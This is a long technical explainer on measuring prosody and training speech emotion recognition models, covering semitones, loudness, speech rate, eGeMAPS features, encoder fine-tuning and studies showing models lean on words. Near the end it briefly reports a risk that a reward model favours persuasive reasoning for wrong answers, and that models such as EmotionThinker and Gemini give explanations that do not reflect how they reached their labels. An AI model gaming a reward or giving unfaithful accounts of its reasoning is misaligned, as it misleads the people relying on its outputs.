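Pitch variation is easier to compare between speakers in semitones than in hertz. Hallur, Thebaud and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Prosody and Rhythm Evaluation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, measured pitch in over 4,000 hours of English conversation. The median standard deviation was 15 Hz for speakers whom a model classified as male and 28 Hz for those it classified as female, so the women's pitch appears to vary almost twice as much. Relative to the groups' median pitches of 122 and 201 Hz,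 however, these figures are roughly 2.0 and 2.2 semitones.

Converting pitch to semitones does not remove differences in average pitch between speakers. In *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages*, Geng, Han and colleagues (2026) used semitones for acted Chinese, German and English speech, and language and gender still accounted for 86% of the variation in average f0 that emotion did not explain. All the German speech came from one man. Using the speaker's own usual pitch as f_ref removes these differences, as a later section describes. The car owner's 190 Hz is 1.9 semitones above a usual pitch of 170 Hz.

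A model that uses prosodic measurements usually needs a few summary numbers rather than the whole track. Suppose the owner's six syllables have one pitch value each, 0.2 seconds apart: 210, 200, 190, 185, 195 and 160 Hz. The table gives common summaries of these values in semitones relative to 170 Hz, and shows how they change if the tracker reports the last syllable an octave too low or marks it as unvoiced and leaves it out.

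| Summary | Correct track | Last syllable an octave low | Last syllable missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.9 | −0.1 | 2.4 |
| Median | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Range (highest minus lowest) | 4.7 | 16.7 | 2.2 |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Slope of best-fitting line, per second | −3.6 | −12.2 | −2.0 |
| Final movement | −3.4 | −15.4 | +0.9 |

Pitch-tracking errors are likely on the last syllable because English speakers often end an utterance in creaky voice, in which the vocal folds vibrate slowly and irregularly, and the pitch may drop below the tracker's floor. In the example, losing that syllable turns a final fall into a slight rise, so a statement could look like a question. Lowering Praat's floor to 30 Hz may recover the creak, but it lengthens the frames to 100 milliseconds and blurs fast pitch changes elsewhere.

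The median hardly changes in either case, which is why careful builders prefer it to the mean and use percentiles instead of the highest and lowest values. Hallur and colleagues drop the lowest and highest tenth of each speaker's pitch values before calculating anything. Trimming also removes genuine peaks and final falls, so it suits long recordings better than single sentences. For single sentences, it is better to find implausible jumps and repair them.

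### Loudness and the microphone

The simplest measure of loudness is the sound level in decibels:

L = 20 · log10(A / A_ref)

A is the root-mean-square amplitude, a kind of average size of the wave, and A_ref is a reference amplitude. Doubling the amplitude adds 6 decibels. People do not hear all frequencies equally well, so some software estimates perceived loudness instead. In *The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS) for Voice Research and Affective Computing*, Eyben, Scherer and colleagues (2016) split each frame into 26 frequency bands, weight them by the ear's sensitivity, take the cube root of each and add them up. A builder can calculate the mean, range and variability of either measurement over a sentence, as for pitch.

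Both measure the sound at the microphone, which may say little about how loudly the person spoke. In an open space, doubling the distance from the mouth takes off about 6 decibels, so leaning back from a phone can look like calming down. *TILES-2018, a longitudinal physiologic and behavioral data set of hospital workers* (2020) describes a test in which researchers played 1,000 recorded sentences to recorders between 15 and 30 centimetres away. The energy measurements changed with distance, while pitch errors stayed under 10 Hz. (For a voice at 120 Hz, 10 Hz is still 1.4 semitones.)

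Automatic gain control causes a similar problem. Many phones and headsets deliberately turn up quiet speech and turn down loud speech, so a murmur and a shout may reach the software at nearly the same level. Dynamic-range compression does this within a sentence, reducing the loudness difference between stressed and unstressed syllables. The usual signs are background noise that gets louder during pauses and measured loudness that barely differs between recordings. Changing gain could also bias plain autocorrelation towards pitches that are too low, for the reason de Cheveigné and Kawahara give for changes in amplitude.

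It is best to switch the processing off. Where that isn't possible, the balance between high and low frequencies is a more reliable measure than the level, because turning the volume up affects both equally. Eyben and colleagues use one such measure, the alpha ratio, which compares the energy between 50 and 1,000 Hz with the energy between 1,000 and 5,000 Hz. But a microphone or codec that alters some frequencies more than others will change that ratio too.

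### Speech rate and articulation rate

Speech rate includes pauses and articulation rate leaves them out. If someone says 12 syllables in 2.4 seconds, of which 0.4 seconds is pause, then

speech rate = 12 / 2.4 = 5 syllables a second

articulation rate = 12 / (2.4 − 0.4) = 6 syllables a second

A person who hesitates may have a low speech rate, which includes pauses, while pronouncing each word at normal speed. In the conversations that Hallur and colleagues measured, the median rate was 176 words a minute with pauses and 238 without. Words are easier to count than syllables if the system already has a transcript, but a word count makes a speaker who uses long words seem slow.

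The result also depends on what counts as a pause. Hallur and colleagues count only silences of at least 0.2 seconds, because shorter ones are hard to tell from the moment of closure before a "p" or "t". The articulation rate is 5.5 syllables a second if the car owner stops for 0.19 seconds after "Fine", but 6.7 if the stop lasts 0.21 seconds.

With a transcript, software can count syllables by looking up each word in a pronouncing dictionary, though fast talkers drop some of them. Without one, it can count peaks in loudness, which roughly match the number of syllables because most syllables have a vowel at their centre and vowels are louder than the consonants around them. Eyben and colleagues use this measure, along with the number of unbroken voiced stretches per second, which they call a pseudo syllable rate. Counting voiced stretches gives a number that is far too low when syllables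 run together. "Fine, do it tomorrow" has six syllables but perhaps only three such stretches, "-ine", "do i-" and "-omorrow". A cough or a slammed door adds a loudness peak, which makes that count too high. An impossible rate, such as 12 syllables a second, usually means the software is counting something other than speech.

Short sentences give unstable speaking rates even when the syllable count is nearly right. One syllable too many or too few would change the owner's rate from 5.5 syllables per second to 6.4 or 4.5. Hallur and colleagues cite evidence that estimates stabilize only after about 12 seconds of speech, and they discard shorter stretches, but an assistant rarely gets that much speech at a time.

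### Jitter, shimmer and harmonics-to-noise ratio

These measures describe how regular the vibration of the vocal folds is. Jitter is the average change in length from one period to the next, divided by the average period:

jitter = mean |T(i) − T(i − 1)| / mean T(i)

Periods of 8.0, 8.1, 7.9 and 8.0 milliseconds differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives a jitter of 1.7%. Shimmer applies the same formula to the height of the wave in each period. The harmonics-to-noise ratio compares the part of the sound that repeats with the part that does not, in decibels:

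HNR = 10 · log10( r(T) / (r(0) − r(T)) )

If the autocorrelation at one period is 99% of its value at zero lag, the harmonics-to-noise ratio is 20 decibels. If it is 50%, the repeating and non-repeating parts are equal and the ratio is 0 decibels. Breathy and hoarse voices have low ratios because escaping air adds noise.

All three need an accurate period, so an octave error in the pitch makes them wrong too. They also depend on tiny differences. One sample is 0.8% of an 8-millisecond period, so without interpolation, rounding alone could produce half the jitter in the example. Background noise disturbs the wave in much the same way as an irregular voice, so a fan can make a clear voice measure as hoarse. Comparing recordings of the same person in a quiet room and a noisy one can reveal this problem. If the voice measures as rougher whenever a dishwasher is running, the noise is affecting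 the measurement.

Filtering does not solve the problem, because it removes the noise that the measure is meant to detect. The recommended method in Praat for analysing voice quality is instead unfiltered cross-correlation. Compressed audio makes the measure less reliable, since codecs save data by discarding fine detail, which may include small differences between periods.

### The eGeMAPS feature set

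Researchers used to choose and calculate these measurements in their own ways, which made their results hard to compare. Eyben and colleagues proposed a standard set after a meeting in Geneva in 2013. They chose measurements that reflect how emotion changes voice production, that had worked in earlier studies, and that software could extract automatically. The extended version, eGeMAPS, takes 25 measurements from each frame of audio and summarises them as 88 numbers per recording.

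| Group | Frame measurements |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Pitch in semitones above 27.5 Hz, jitter, centre and bandwidth of the first three formants |
| Energy | Loudness, shimmer, harmonics-to-noise ratio |
| Spectrum | Balance of high and low frequencies, strength of formants and harmonics, broad spectral shape, change between frames |

Most measurements yield a mean and a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Pitch and loudness also yield percentiles and the slopes of their rises and falls. Six more numbers describe timing, including loudness peaks per second and the average length of voiced stretches. No separate number describes the final rise or fall in pitch, so a builder who wants to detect questions has to add one.

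The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is a poor measure of pitch variation in semitones, because it depends on where the scale starts. If zero is set at 27.5 Hz, a standard deviation of 2 semitones gives a coefficient of 0.078 for a voice averaging 120 Hz and 0.058 for one averaging 200 Hz, although both voices vary by the same amount. Multiplying the coefficient by the mean in semitones recovers the standard deviation.

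The small set loses little accuracy. Eyben and colleagues averaged results over five databases, including one of singing, and found that classifiers using the 88 numbers separated high from low arousal with an average recall of 79.7%, compared with 78.0% for a set of 6,373. For valence, the figures were 66.4% and 67.2%. When they chose the best settings for each database, larger sets usually did better. Researchers now also use eGeMAPS to interpret neural models. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested whether they could recover ten of its measurements, such as average pitch and jitter, from the internal vectors of speech encoders. *What Does a Pathological Speech Assessment Model Know about Acoustic Features?* (2026) uses eGeMAPS to examine a model that assesses the speech of people with oral and throat cancer.

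Very short utterances are a problem for nearly all 88 measurements in the set. Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Voice Matter?*, studied telephone calls between patients and an automated clinical agent, in which about 59% of the patients' turns were one or two words long. To see how much speech each measurement needs, they selected turns of at least six seconds and cut 15 random windows from each. They then scored how well windows from the same turn agreed compared with windows from different turns, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. On acted speech, average loudness scored 0.76 with half-second windows, but the variability of the second formant became reliable only with windows of about six seconds. On the real calls, none of the 88 measurements reached 0.70 with half-second windows.

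Michael and colleagues ruled out the telephone's narrow frequency range as the cause, because filtering the acted speech to the same range made the measurements slightly more reliable. Some of the disagreement must reflect real changes in the speaker's pitch and loudness over six seconds. Software will calculate all 88 numbers even for a half-second "no" and give no warning, so the builder has to set a minimum length below which the system combines several turns or gives no estimate.

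## What the measurements say about emotion and manner of speaking

Angry and happy people both tend to speak higher, louder and faster than usual, while sad people tend to speak lower, more quietly and more slowly. A standard reference for this pattern is a 1996 study by the psychologists Rainer Banse and Klaus Scherer, who recorded actors performing 14 emotions. Researchers cite it to make the point that signs of arousal are plentiful in the voice but signs of valence are hard to find.

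Juslin and Laukka's *Communication of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance* (2003) gives the broadest count, covering 104 studies of emotional voices. The studies used different baselines, so Juslin and Laukka could not average the measurements. Instead, they sorted each finding into a category such as high, medium or low, mostly following the original researchers' interpretation. The table gives the most common category for each emotion and the number of findings in it.

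| Measurement | Anger | Happiness | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pitch | High, 33 of 43 | High, 34 of 38 | High, 28 of 39 | Low, 40 of 45 |
| Pitch variation | High, 27 of 35 | High, 33 of 36 | Low, 17 of 32 | Low, 31 of 34 |
| Loudness | High, 30 of 32 | High, 20 of 26 | High, 11 of 22 | Low, 29 of 32 |
| Speech rate | Fast, 28 of 35 | Fast, 22 of 33 | Fast, 24 of 29 | Slow, 30 of 36 |
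| High-frequency energy | High, 22 of 22 | High, 13 of 17 | High, 8 of 16 | Low, 19 of 19 |

In every row, anger and happiness change the measurement in the same direction, so direction alone doesn't distinguish them. Fearful speech was loud in 11 findings and quiet in 8. Juslin and Laukka suggest that researchers have used "fear" for both mild fear, which seems to make people quiet, and panic, which makes them loud.

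These counts are of findings, not utterances. Thirty of 32 findings put anger in the loud category, which means that angry speech was louder on average nearly every time someone checked, though the difference may have been small. It does not mean that 94% of angry sentences are loud. Most of the studies used acted emotion, and many recorded only one speaker.

Juslin and Laukka conclude that each emotion has its own acoustic pattern, which arousal and valence alone don't explain. As evidence, they report that 27 of 32 predictions that Scherer made from physiology were in the right direction. *The Sound of Emotional Prosody*, a later review covering nearly three decades of research, describes the link between acoustics and emotional states as still unclear. The counts are good evidence that sadness sounds different from anger. Any pattern that distinguishes anger from happiness would have to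 lie in the size of the changes, or in features that researchers have measured less often.

### Why anger and joy are hard to tell apart

In 1857 the philosopher Herbert Spencer proposed a general law that "feeling is a stimulus to muscular action". The law fits the effects of arousal on the larynx and breathing described earlier, but pleasantness has no comparable effect on the muscles that control pitch.

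Smiling tends to raise the formants and frowning tends to lower them, which might help distinguish positive from negative emotions. But the first formant was also high in all six findings on angry speech, probably because a tense voice narrows the throat and shortens the vocal tract. Juslin and Laukka noticed that pitch, loudness and timing seemed steadier in positive emotions than in negative ones, but for the voice they had only two findings on happiness and three on anger.

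Listeners tell anger from happiness fairly well, so the sound must contain some information about valence. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, listeners in the reviewed studies averaged 0.93 for anger and 0.87 for happiness when the speaker came from their own culture. When the speaker came from another culture, they averaged 0.91 for anger and 0.74 for happiness. The vocal signs of happiness may therefore be partly a local convention, so a model trained in one country might not learn the signs used in another.

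Models also estimate arousal better than valence. *Looking for Affect in Spontaneous Finnish Speech through Linguistic Interpretability* (2026) describes earlier models that estimated listeners' ratings of unscripted Finnish from sound alone. Their concordance with the ratings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.69 for arousal and 0.27 for valence. A new model that also used the words reached 0.43 for valence and stayed at 0.69 for arousal. The models differed in other ways too, but a generally better model would probably have improved on arousal as well, which suggests that the gain in valence came from the words.

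*Going Retro* (2023) changed the prosody of synthetic speech according to simple rules and asked listeners what they heard. The rules conveyed arousal, but only partly conveyed valence. For valence, they assumed that a more pleasant state has a higher pitch, which would also make an angry voice sound pleasant.

If the car owner's sentence is higher-pitched, louder and faster than usual, the measurements support the conclusion that the owner sounds more aroused than usual. Telling annoyance from delight also requires evidence from voice quality, the words or the situation.

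### Mandarin, German and English compared

Geng and colleagues estimated the size of these effects in acted speech. They took angry, happy, sad and neutral speech from existing collections. The Mandarin recordings came from ten speakers, the German from one professional actor, and the English from IEMOCAP, the corpus of actors working in pairs. They compared each emotion's speech with neutral speech, allowing for language and gender.

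| Difference from neutral speech | Anger | Happiness | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pitch (semitones) | +4.8 | +4.6 | +0.4, not significant |
| Lowest pitch (semitones) | +4.6 | +4.2 | +1.2, not significant |
| Highest pitch (semitones) | +3.5 | +3.7 | −1.6, not significant |
| Time per syllable or word (milliseconds) | −5, not significant | −13, not significant | +45 |

Anger would raise a 120 Hz voice by 4.8 semitones to 158 Hz, an easily noticeable change, but happiness would raise it almost as much, to 156 Hz. The order also varied between languages, with pitch highest for happiness in Mandarin and for anger in German and English.

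The lowest pitch rose about as much as the highest, so the voices became higher without covering a wider range. This fits poorly with older findings that pitch varies more in anger and happiness. However, octave errors distort the highest and lowest values most, so the older findings are probably more reliable.

Sad speech was slower in the study by Geng and colleagues. They write that speech rate increased in sadness, but they measured time per syllable in Mandarin and per word in the other two languages, so a larger number means slower speech. When each language was analyzed separately, emotion had a significant effect on rate only in Mandarin. Variation in loudness within a sentence did not differ significantly between emotions in any of the three languages.

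Emotion explained only about 8% of the total variation in average pitch. Language and gender, as noted earlier, accounted for 86% of the rest, and nearly all of that was gender. Once language and gender are known, the remaining spread is about 2.8 semitones. If the values follow a bell curve, a rough calculation suggests that a program given both could classify about 80% of sentences correctly as neutral or angry from average pitch alone, using a cutoff midway between the two. Without the speaker's gender, it would classify roughly 60% correctly. Even with both language and gender, it would be right only 52% of the time when choosing between angry and happy speech, barely better than chance.

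Emotional changes in pitch are easier to detect against a single speaker's baseline, as recordings in German, Mandarin and English illustrate. The German recordings contain one male actor, while the Mandarin ones mix five men and five women. In separate tests of each language, emotion had a far clearer effect on average pitch in German than in Mandarin, with test statistics of 111 and 6.4. The published figures imply that pitch within a single emotion varied by about 1.3 semitones in German and 5.6 in Mandarin, so a shift of a few semitones is easier to detect in the German recordings. The English recordings also mixed speakers. Their spread was about 6 semitones, and the effect of emotion on average pitch was not significant.

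However, one actor cannot represent German speakers, and Geng and colleagues mention that he may be reserved. The three collections also differ in recording conditions and acting style, so a difference between them may have nothing to do with language. The 4.8 semitones were measured in acted speech, and mildly annoyed callers will probably show much less.

Geng and colleagues also compared people with models. Six Chinese listeners who had never learned German and six German listeners who had never learned Chinese identified which of four emotions was expressed in 144 clips. All twelve spoke good English. The models were speech encoders pretrained on Chinese or German and then trained on labelled emotional speech. The table gives the percentage each got right, where guessing would give 25%.

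| | Mandarin clips | German clips | English clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese listeners | 80 | 73 | 64 |
| German listeners | 83 | 92 | 74 |
| Best model trained on emotional speech in that language | 94 | 99 | 68 |
| Best model trained on the other of Mandarin and German | 59 | 71 | |

People handled an unfamiliar language better than models did. German listeners did slightly better than Chinese listeners on Mandarin, though with six people in each group this may be chance. The models' high scores in a familiar language are less impressive than they look, because each model had trained on hundreds of clips from the same collection as the test. In German, the training and test clips also came from the same actor, so a score of 99% shows that a model can learn how one man performs four emotions. On the improvised English clips, the best model scored between the two groups of listeners.

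The mistakes also fit the earlier evidence. Chinese listeners heard 24% of the angry Mandarin clips as happy but never heard a happy clip as angry. The model trained on German confused the two emotions in Mandarin more often than people did.

### Signs of how someone is speaking

Some manners of speaking are physically more distinctive than any emotion. In a whisper, for example, the vocal folds do not vibrate. Air passing through the gap between them makes a hiss, which the vocal tract shapes into recognisable vowels. A whispered "Fine, do it tomorrow" would still have about six loudness peaks but almost no voiced frames, so a program can detect whispering by looking for syllables without voicing. It should then ignore pitch, jitter and the harmonics-to-noise ratio, which are not meaningful in a whisper. Otherwise, software that records missing pitch as zero may represent the whisper as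 a quiet voice with very low pitch, which resembles sadness.

Speech language models can fail to detect even a sign as obvious as whispering. In the comparison by Koduru and colleagues described earlier, one model recognised 94% of whispers and another about 1%.

Shouting is easy to measure, but it can easily be mistaken for anger. A shout needs high air pressure, which raises loudness and pitch and strengthens the high frequencies. Vowels also tend to get longer, and the first formant rises as the jaw opens. Apart from the longer vowels, this is close to the pattern for anger, so an assistant can misjudge someone who is only calling to it from upstairs. Automatic gain control may hide the loudness of a shout, but the extra high-frequency energy usually remains.

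Hesitation appears mainly in timing. People stop mid-phrase, stretch a syllable, restart a word, or fill the gap with an "um" at a fairly level pitch. If a speaker says "Fine, um, do it... tomorrow", speech rate falls, but the articulation rate of the words may stay normal. Pauses alone are ambiguous because they are also common in sad speech, where 11 of the 12 findings that Juslin and Laukka collected showed a large proportion of them. A transcript that keeps the "um" helps, but many speech recognisers delete it. Models also do badly with confused speech, a related style. The model that recognised 94% of whispers identified under 4% of confused speech.

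English speakers often end a yes-or-no question with a rise in pitch, and the rise may be the only difference between "Do it tomorrow" as an instruction and as a query. A question beginning with "when" or "why" usually falls in pitch at the end, like a statement, though some people habitually end statements with a rise. Mandarin speakers use pitch to distinguish words, so they tend to mark a question by raising the pitch of a longer stretch of the sentence. Software that detects questions therefore has to take into account the pitch contour of the last few syllables, the grammar and the language. It also has to account for emotion, because all seven findings on the overall pitch contour of happy speech showed an upward movement.

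No single vocal pattern marks sarcasm. English speakers often slow down, stretch the important word and either flatten their pitch or exaggerate it, but they do the same when bored or when talking to a toddler. "Fine" is sarcastic when the tone contradicts the word or the situation, so a detector has to compare the tone with both. In Billa's sarcasm test, the score was 68% with audio and 60% with the transcript, which suggests that tone helped but that most of the score was available from the words.

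Reading aloud differs from spontaneous speech mainly in regularity. Readers pause at punctuation, keep a steady pace and seldom say "um". People speaking spontaneously pause in less predictable places, rush through familiar phrases and run sounds together. The difference matters even for systems that aren't designed to detect it, because many emotion corpora use scripted sentences. A model trained on these corpora may treat an ordinary pause for thought as a sign of sadness.

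### One measurement, several causes

Fast speech can mean excitement, hurry or habit. Suppose three car owners each say "Fine, do it tomorrow" at 5.5 syllables a second. The first normally speaks at four syllables a second but has just heard that the repair is free and is talking faster, probably with higher pitch and loudness too. The second is about to board a train and has cut out every pause, but is speaking at close to normal pitch. The third always talks at 5.5 syllables a second and would sound subdued at four.

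A baseline of the speaker's usual rate is enough to identify someone who always talks fast. Distinguishing agitation from hurry takes further measurements or some knowledge of the situation, and may still fail, because people who are about to miss a train are often agitated as well. Juslin and Laukka report that tempo had less influence on listeners' judgements of emotion in music when the melodies had different usual tempos. They suspect that listeners make a similar allowance for people who usually talk fast or slowly.

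Other measurements are just as ambiguous.

| Measurement | Emotional causes | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Fast speech | Anger, happiness, fear | Hurry, habit, a well-rehearsed phrase |
| High and loud | Anger, happiness, panic | A noisy street, a listener in another room |
| Quiet | Sadness, mild fear | Whispering, privacy, a distant microphone |
| Many pauses | Sadness | Choosing words, checking a diary, a poor connection |
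| Rising pitch | Happiness, fear | A question, an unfinished list, habit |

Combining measurements helps less than the number in the table suggests, because many of them change together, as pitch and loudness do when air pressure rises. Juslin and Laukka see this overlap as useful to human listeners, who can miss one cue and still recognise a broad emotion from the rest. But the overlapping cues carry little information about finer distinctions, such as those between different kinds of anger.

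Developers can limit the damage from misread emotions by storing what the system measured separately from its guess about the cause. An assistant can use "speaking 40% faster than usual" without knowing the cause, since a short reply suits both an excited user and one who is running for a train.

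## Training a model on the sound and not the words

A program could label the emotion in the car owner's sentence in three ways. A small classifier could use measurements such as pitch and loudness, a pretrained speech encoder could turn the sound into vectors for an added output layer, or a speech language model could answer a question about the recording in plain English. The encoder and the language model can pick up the words as well as the tone. Because "fine" is a mildly positive word, a model that relies on it may label the sentence contented regardless of how the owner said it.

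### A classifier on measured features

This kind of model takes in a short list of acoustic measurements, such as the 88 in eGeMAPS, and produces a probability for each emotion. A simple neural network with 88 inputs, one hidden layer of 64 units and four emotions as outputs has about 6,000 weights. Training adjusts these weights to lower the cross-entropy between the network's probabilities and the emotion labels, and a laptop can finish it in minutes.

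The classifier receives almost no information about the words, because averaging over a sentence discards the order of the sounds. One-word turns are an exception, because formants depend on the vowel, and "yes" and "no" therefore give different formant values even when spoken in the same tone.

Measured features are less accurate. In a comparison of 43 models, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues classified four emotions in MSP-Podcast with an average recall of 48 to 49% using eGeMAPS and 57% using a large HuBERT encoder, compared with 25% for guessing. Measured features still make sense for a product that has to work offline, has only a few hundred labelled recordings, or has to let someone see why a score changed. They may also be enough for a product that only needs arousal.

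### A pretrained encoder with an output layer

Speech encoders learn mostly from unlabelled recordings. In wav2vec 2.0, the first layers turn the waveform into a vector for every 20 milliseconds. The training program then hides some stretches, and the later layers, called transformer layers, use the surrounding sound to pick the right content for each gap from several candidates. HuBERT instead predicts which group of similar sounds the hidden stretch belongs to, and WavLM adds noise and overlapping speakers to that task. Learning which sounds go together in words makes it much easier to fill a gap in the middle of "tomorrow", so this training teaches an encoder about language as well as voices.

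To make an emotion recogniser, a builder averages the vectors over the utterance and adds a small output layer. Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, describe a well-known example. It started as a wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on 63,000 hours of speech, and the team then trained it on an 84-hour version of MSP-Podcast to estimate arousal, valence and dominance. The objective was a high concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), the measure of agreement used earlier for ratings:

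CCC = 2ρσ_xσ_y / (σ_x² + σ_y² + (μ_x − μ_y)²)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the model's estimates (x) and the listeners' ratings (y), and ρ is the ordinary correlation between them. The CCC is lower when the estimates stay too close to the middle of the scale. If the estimates rise and fall exactly with the ratings and have the same mean but half the standard deviation, ρ is 1 but the CCC is 0.8.

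The builder also has to decide how much of the encoder to change. The cheapest choice is to freeze it and train only the output layer. Fine-tuning adjusts the transformer layers too, and in this example it raised the CCC for arousal from 0.70 to 0.75. Low-rank adapters are a compromise. Each layer multiplies its input by large grids of weights, and for each grid W the builder freezes W and trains a correction made from two thin grids, B and A:

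W′ = W + BA

If W is 1,024 by 1,024, it contains about a million weights. If B is 1,024 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,024, the correction has 16,384 weights, about 1.6% as many. Training takes less memory, and one copy of the encoder can serve several tasks, each with its own small file of corrections.

Fine-tuning is not always worth the effort. In *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues compared a fine-tuned WavLM with a frozen Whisper, a speech recogniser's encoder. Both had a macro-F1 of about 0.38, and training on top of the frozen Whisper took about 15 hours of GPU time and 12 GB of memory. Fine-tuning can also fail completely. In the comparison of 43 models, several encoders ended up at chance level, and these were the ones whose early layers had changed most. If a fine-tuned model scores 25%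 on four emotions, which is chance level, it is worth trying smaller training steps before concluding that the data is at fault.

### Rare emotions

Feng and colleagues' training data contained 29,243 neutral clips and only 1,120 fearful ones, so a model could do well in training without ever predicting fear. The standard remedy is to weight the cross-entropy loss, multiplying each clip's penalty by a number that is larger for rarer emotions. If the weights are inversely proportional to frequency, a fearful clip's weight is about 26 times that of a neutral clip.

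Feng and colleagues also made new examples by combining a clip of a common emotion with a clip of a rare one and averaging their labels. On validation data, average precision for the rare emotions rose from 0.30 to 0.34, but macro-F1 barely changed.

In *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition*, Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues instead discarded clips of the common emotions until all emotions were equally frequent. This removed more than four fifths of the data, yet the CCC for valence on validation data rose from 0.56 to 0.73. The gain may not carry over to new recordings. On the hidden test set, a single model trained this way scored 0.62 for valence, about the same as the organisers' baseline.

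Giving rare emotions more weight in training and discarding examples of common ones both inflate the probabilities a model assigns to rare emotions. Suppose a model is trained as if fearful and neutral speech were equally common, and it gives each a probability of 50% for a recording. If neutral speech is really 26 times as common, the probability of fear should be 1 in 27, or about 4%. A product that acts on these probabilities has to correct them using how often each emotion occurs in its own users' speech.

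### A speech language model asked in words

A speech language model takes in a recording and a written question, such as "Does this speaker sound annoyed?" It is trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, and emotion is usually one of many subjects in the training data. A builder can start without labelled recordings and can add "confused" to the possible answers by typing it. However, the model may favour a few answers, so the builder needs labelled recordings to test it.

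This approach works well for prototypes, questions that change often, and analysis of recorded calls, where nobody is waiting for an answer. It works much less well when a small device has to reply quickly. The sizes and delays below are approximate.

| | Measured features | Pretrained encoder | Speech language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Dozens of numbers | Waveform | Waveform and a question |
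| Training objective | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy or CCC | Predicting text, sometimes with rewards |
| Rare emotions | Weighting | Weighting, discarding or combining clips | Naming them in the question, adding examples |
| Weights | Thousands | About 100 million to over a billion | Usually billions |
| Delay after the speaker stops | Milliseconds | Usually under a second | Under a second for one word, several seconds for an explanation |
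| Where it runs | Almost any device | A recent phone, for smaller encoders | A server or a powerful laptop |

### Teaching a model to recognise pitch and stress

A speech language model can write fluently about emotion even if it can't tell a high voice from a low one. *EmotionThinker* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni on the pitch, energy, speed, intonation and word stress of 1,000 recordings. The model was right 26 to 30% of the time on each feature.

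They therefore trained the model on prosody first, using about 500 hours of material. Some questions were directly about the pitch or speed of a clip. For others, software made higher, louder or faster copies of a sentence and joined them, and the model had to name the order, such as low, high, medium. The copies had the same words and the same speaker, so the model could answer only from the prosody. Another set covered sentences whose meaning depends on which word is stressed. After this training, the model scored 60% on intonation and 69 to 75% on the other four properties.

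The next stage was reinforcement learning. The model produced eight answers to each question, and training made the better-rewarded ones more likely. The correct emotion earned a reward with a weight of 1, good reasoning 0.5 and the required format 0.3. A second model scored the reasoning, which created a risk of rewarding persuasive explanations for wrong answers. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by multiplying the reasoning reward by a factor, τ. If the correct answers had reasoning scores at least as high on average as the wrong ones, τ was 1. Otherwise,

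τ = exp(average score of correct answers − average score of wrong answers)

For example, averages of 0.6 for correct answers and 0.9 for wrong ones give a τ of 0.74.

The finished model, EmotionThinker, averaged 69% on four emotion corpora, compared with 51% for the original Qwen2.5-Omni. Prosody training alone added less than two points, and most of the gain came during reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues argue that the model needed prosody training before it could reason about emotion. This is plausible but untested, because all six training variants they compare start from the prosody-trained model. To test it, they would have to run the same reinforcement learning on the original model.

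Accuracy rose from 46 to 78% on IEMOCAP, which also supplied training data, but only from 65 to 72% on RAVDESS, which was not used in training. The RAVDESS result better shows how much more the model gets from the sound, because every actor in that dataset speaks the same two sentences.

EmotionThinker's explanations are not reliable evidence of how it reached an answer. It learned to write them from examples by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was given a written list of measurements, the transcript and the correct emotion, and was told to write as though it did not know the emotion. An explanation that mentions low pitch may therefore describe the voice correctly without giving the real reason for the label. Other models can also produce explanations for wrong answers. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (Dutta, 2026) shows that Gemini 3 labelled a recording "happy"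 and gave an explanation, although all six human annotators had heard fear.

### Where the gains on valence came from

The wav2vec 2.0 model trained on MSP-Podcast scored 0.63 for valence, the scale that is hardest to estimate from a voice. An earlier system, once among the best, had scored 0.38. Johannes Wagner and colleagues, who first reported the gain, seemed to have made progress, but they also found signs that the model was using the words. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, including Wagner, investigated further.

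Software transcribed the test recordings, and a speech synthesiser then read the transcripts in a neutral voice. This removed the speakers' tone but kept most of the words. The table gives the fine-tuned model's concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) on the original and synthesised recordings.

| | Original recordings | Neutral synthetic voice |
|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.745 | 0.041 |
| Valence | 0.634 | 0.386 |
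| Dominance | 0.635 | 0.048 |

When the speech had no emotional tone, the model could no longer estimate arousal or dominance, but it estimated valence about as well as the earlier system had from real voices. The result probably understates how much the model uses words, because the transcripts had a 35% error rate. People often say pleasant things in a pleasant tone, in which case the words and the tone would lead to the same valence estimate, so the result does not mean that 61% of the estimate comes from words.

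A second experiment used synthetic sentences about air travel. On a valence scale from 0 to 1, sentences with negative words such as "dreadful" averaged 0.40, neutral ones 0.57 and positive ones 0.69. Adding a negation lowered all three averages, even though "not dreadful" is milder than "dreadful", but only the drop for neutral sentences was statistically significant. Listeners had given slightly lower valence ratings to training clips with more negations, and the model had apparently learned to associate "not" with lower valence.

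Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues then probed the encoder's layers. A probe is a small network trained to predict a property of a recording, such as the number of nouns, from the vectors in one layer. If it succeeds, the vectors contain that information. Fine-tuning for emotion left most properties about as easy to predict as before, but it cut the error in predicting the number of negations by 70%.

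With the encoder frozen, the model scored close to zero on synthetic speech for all three scales, so its use of words came from fine-tuning. The frozen model's valence and dominance scores on real recordings may be swapped in the paper's table. The table gives its valence score as 0.592, which would mean that it did nearly as well as the fine-tuned one without using the words, but the paper also describes fine-tuning as crucial for good valence estimates.

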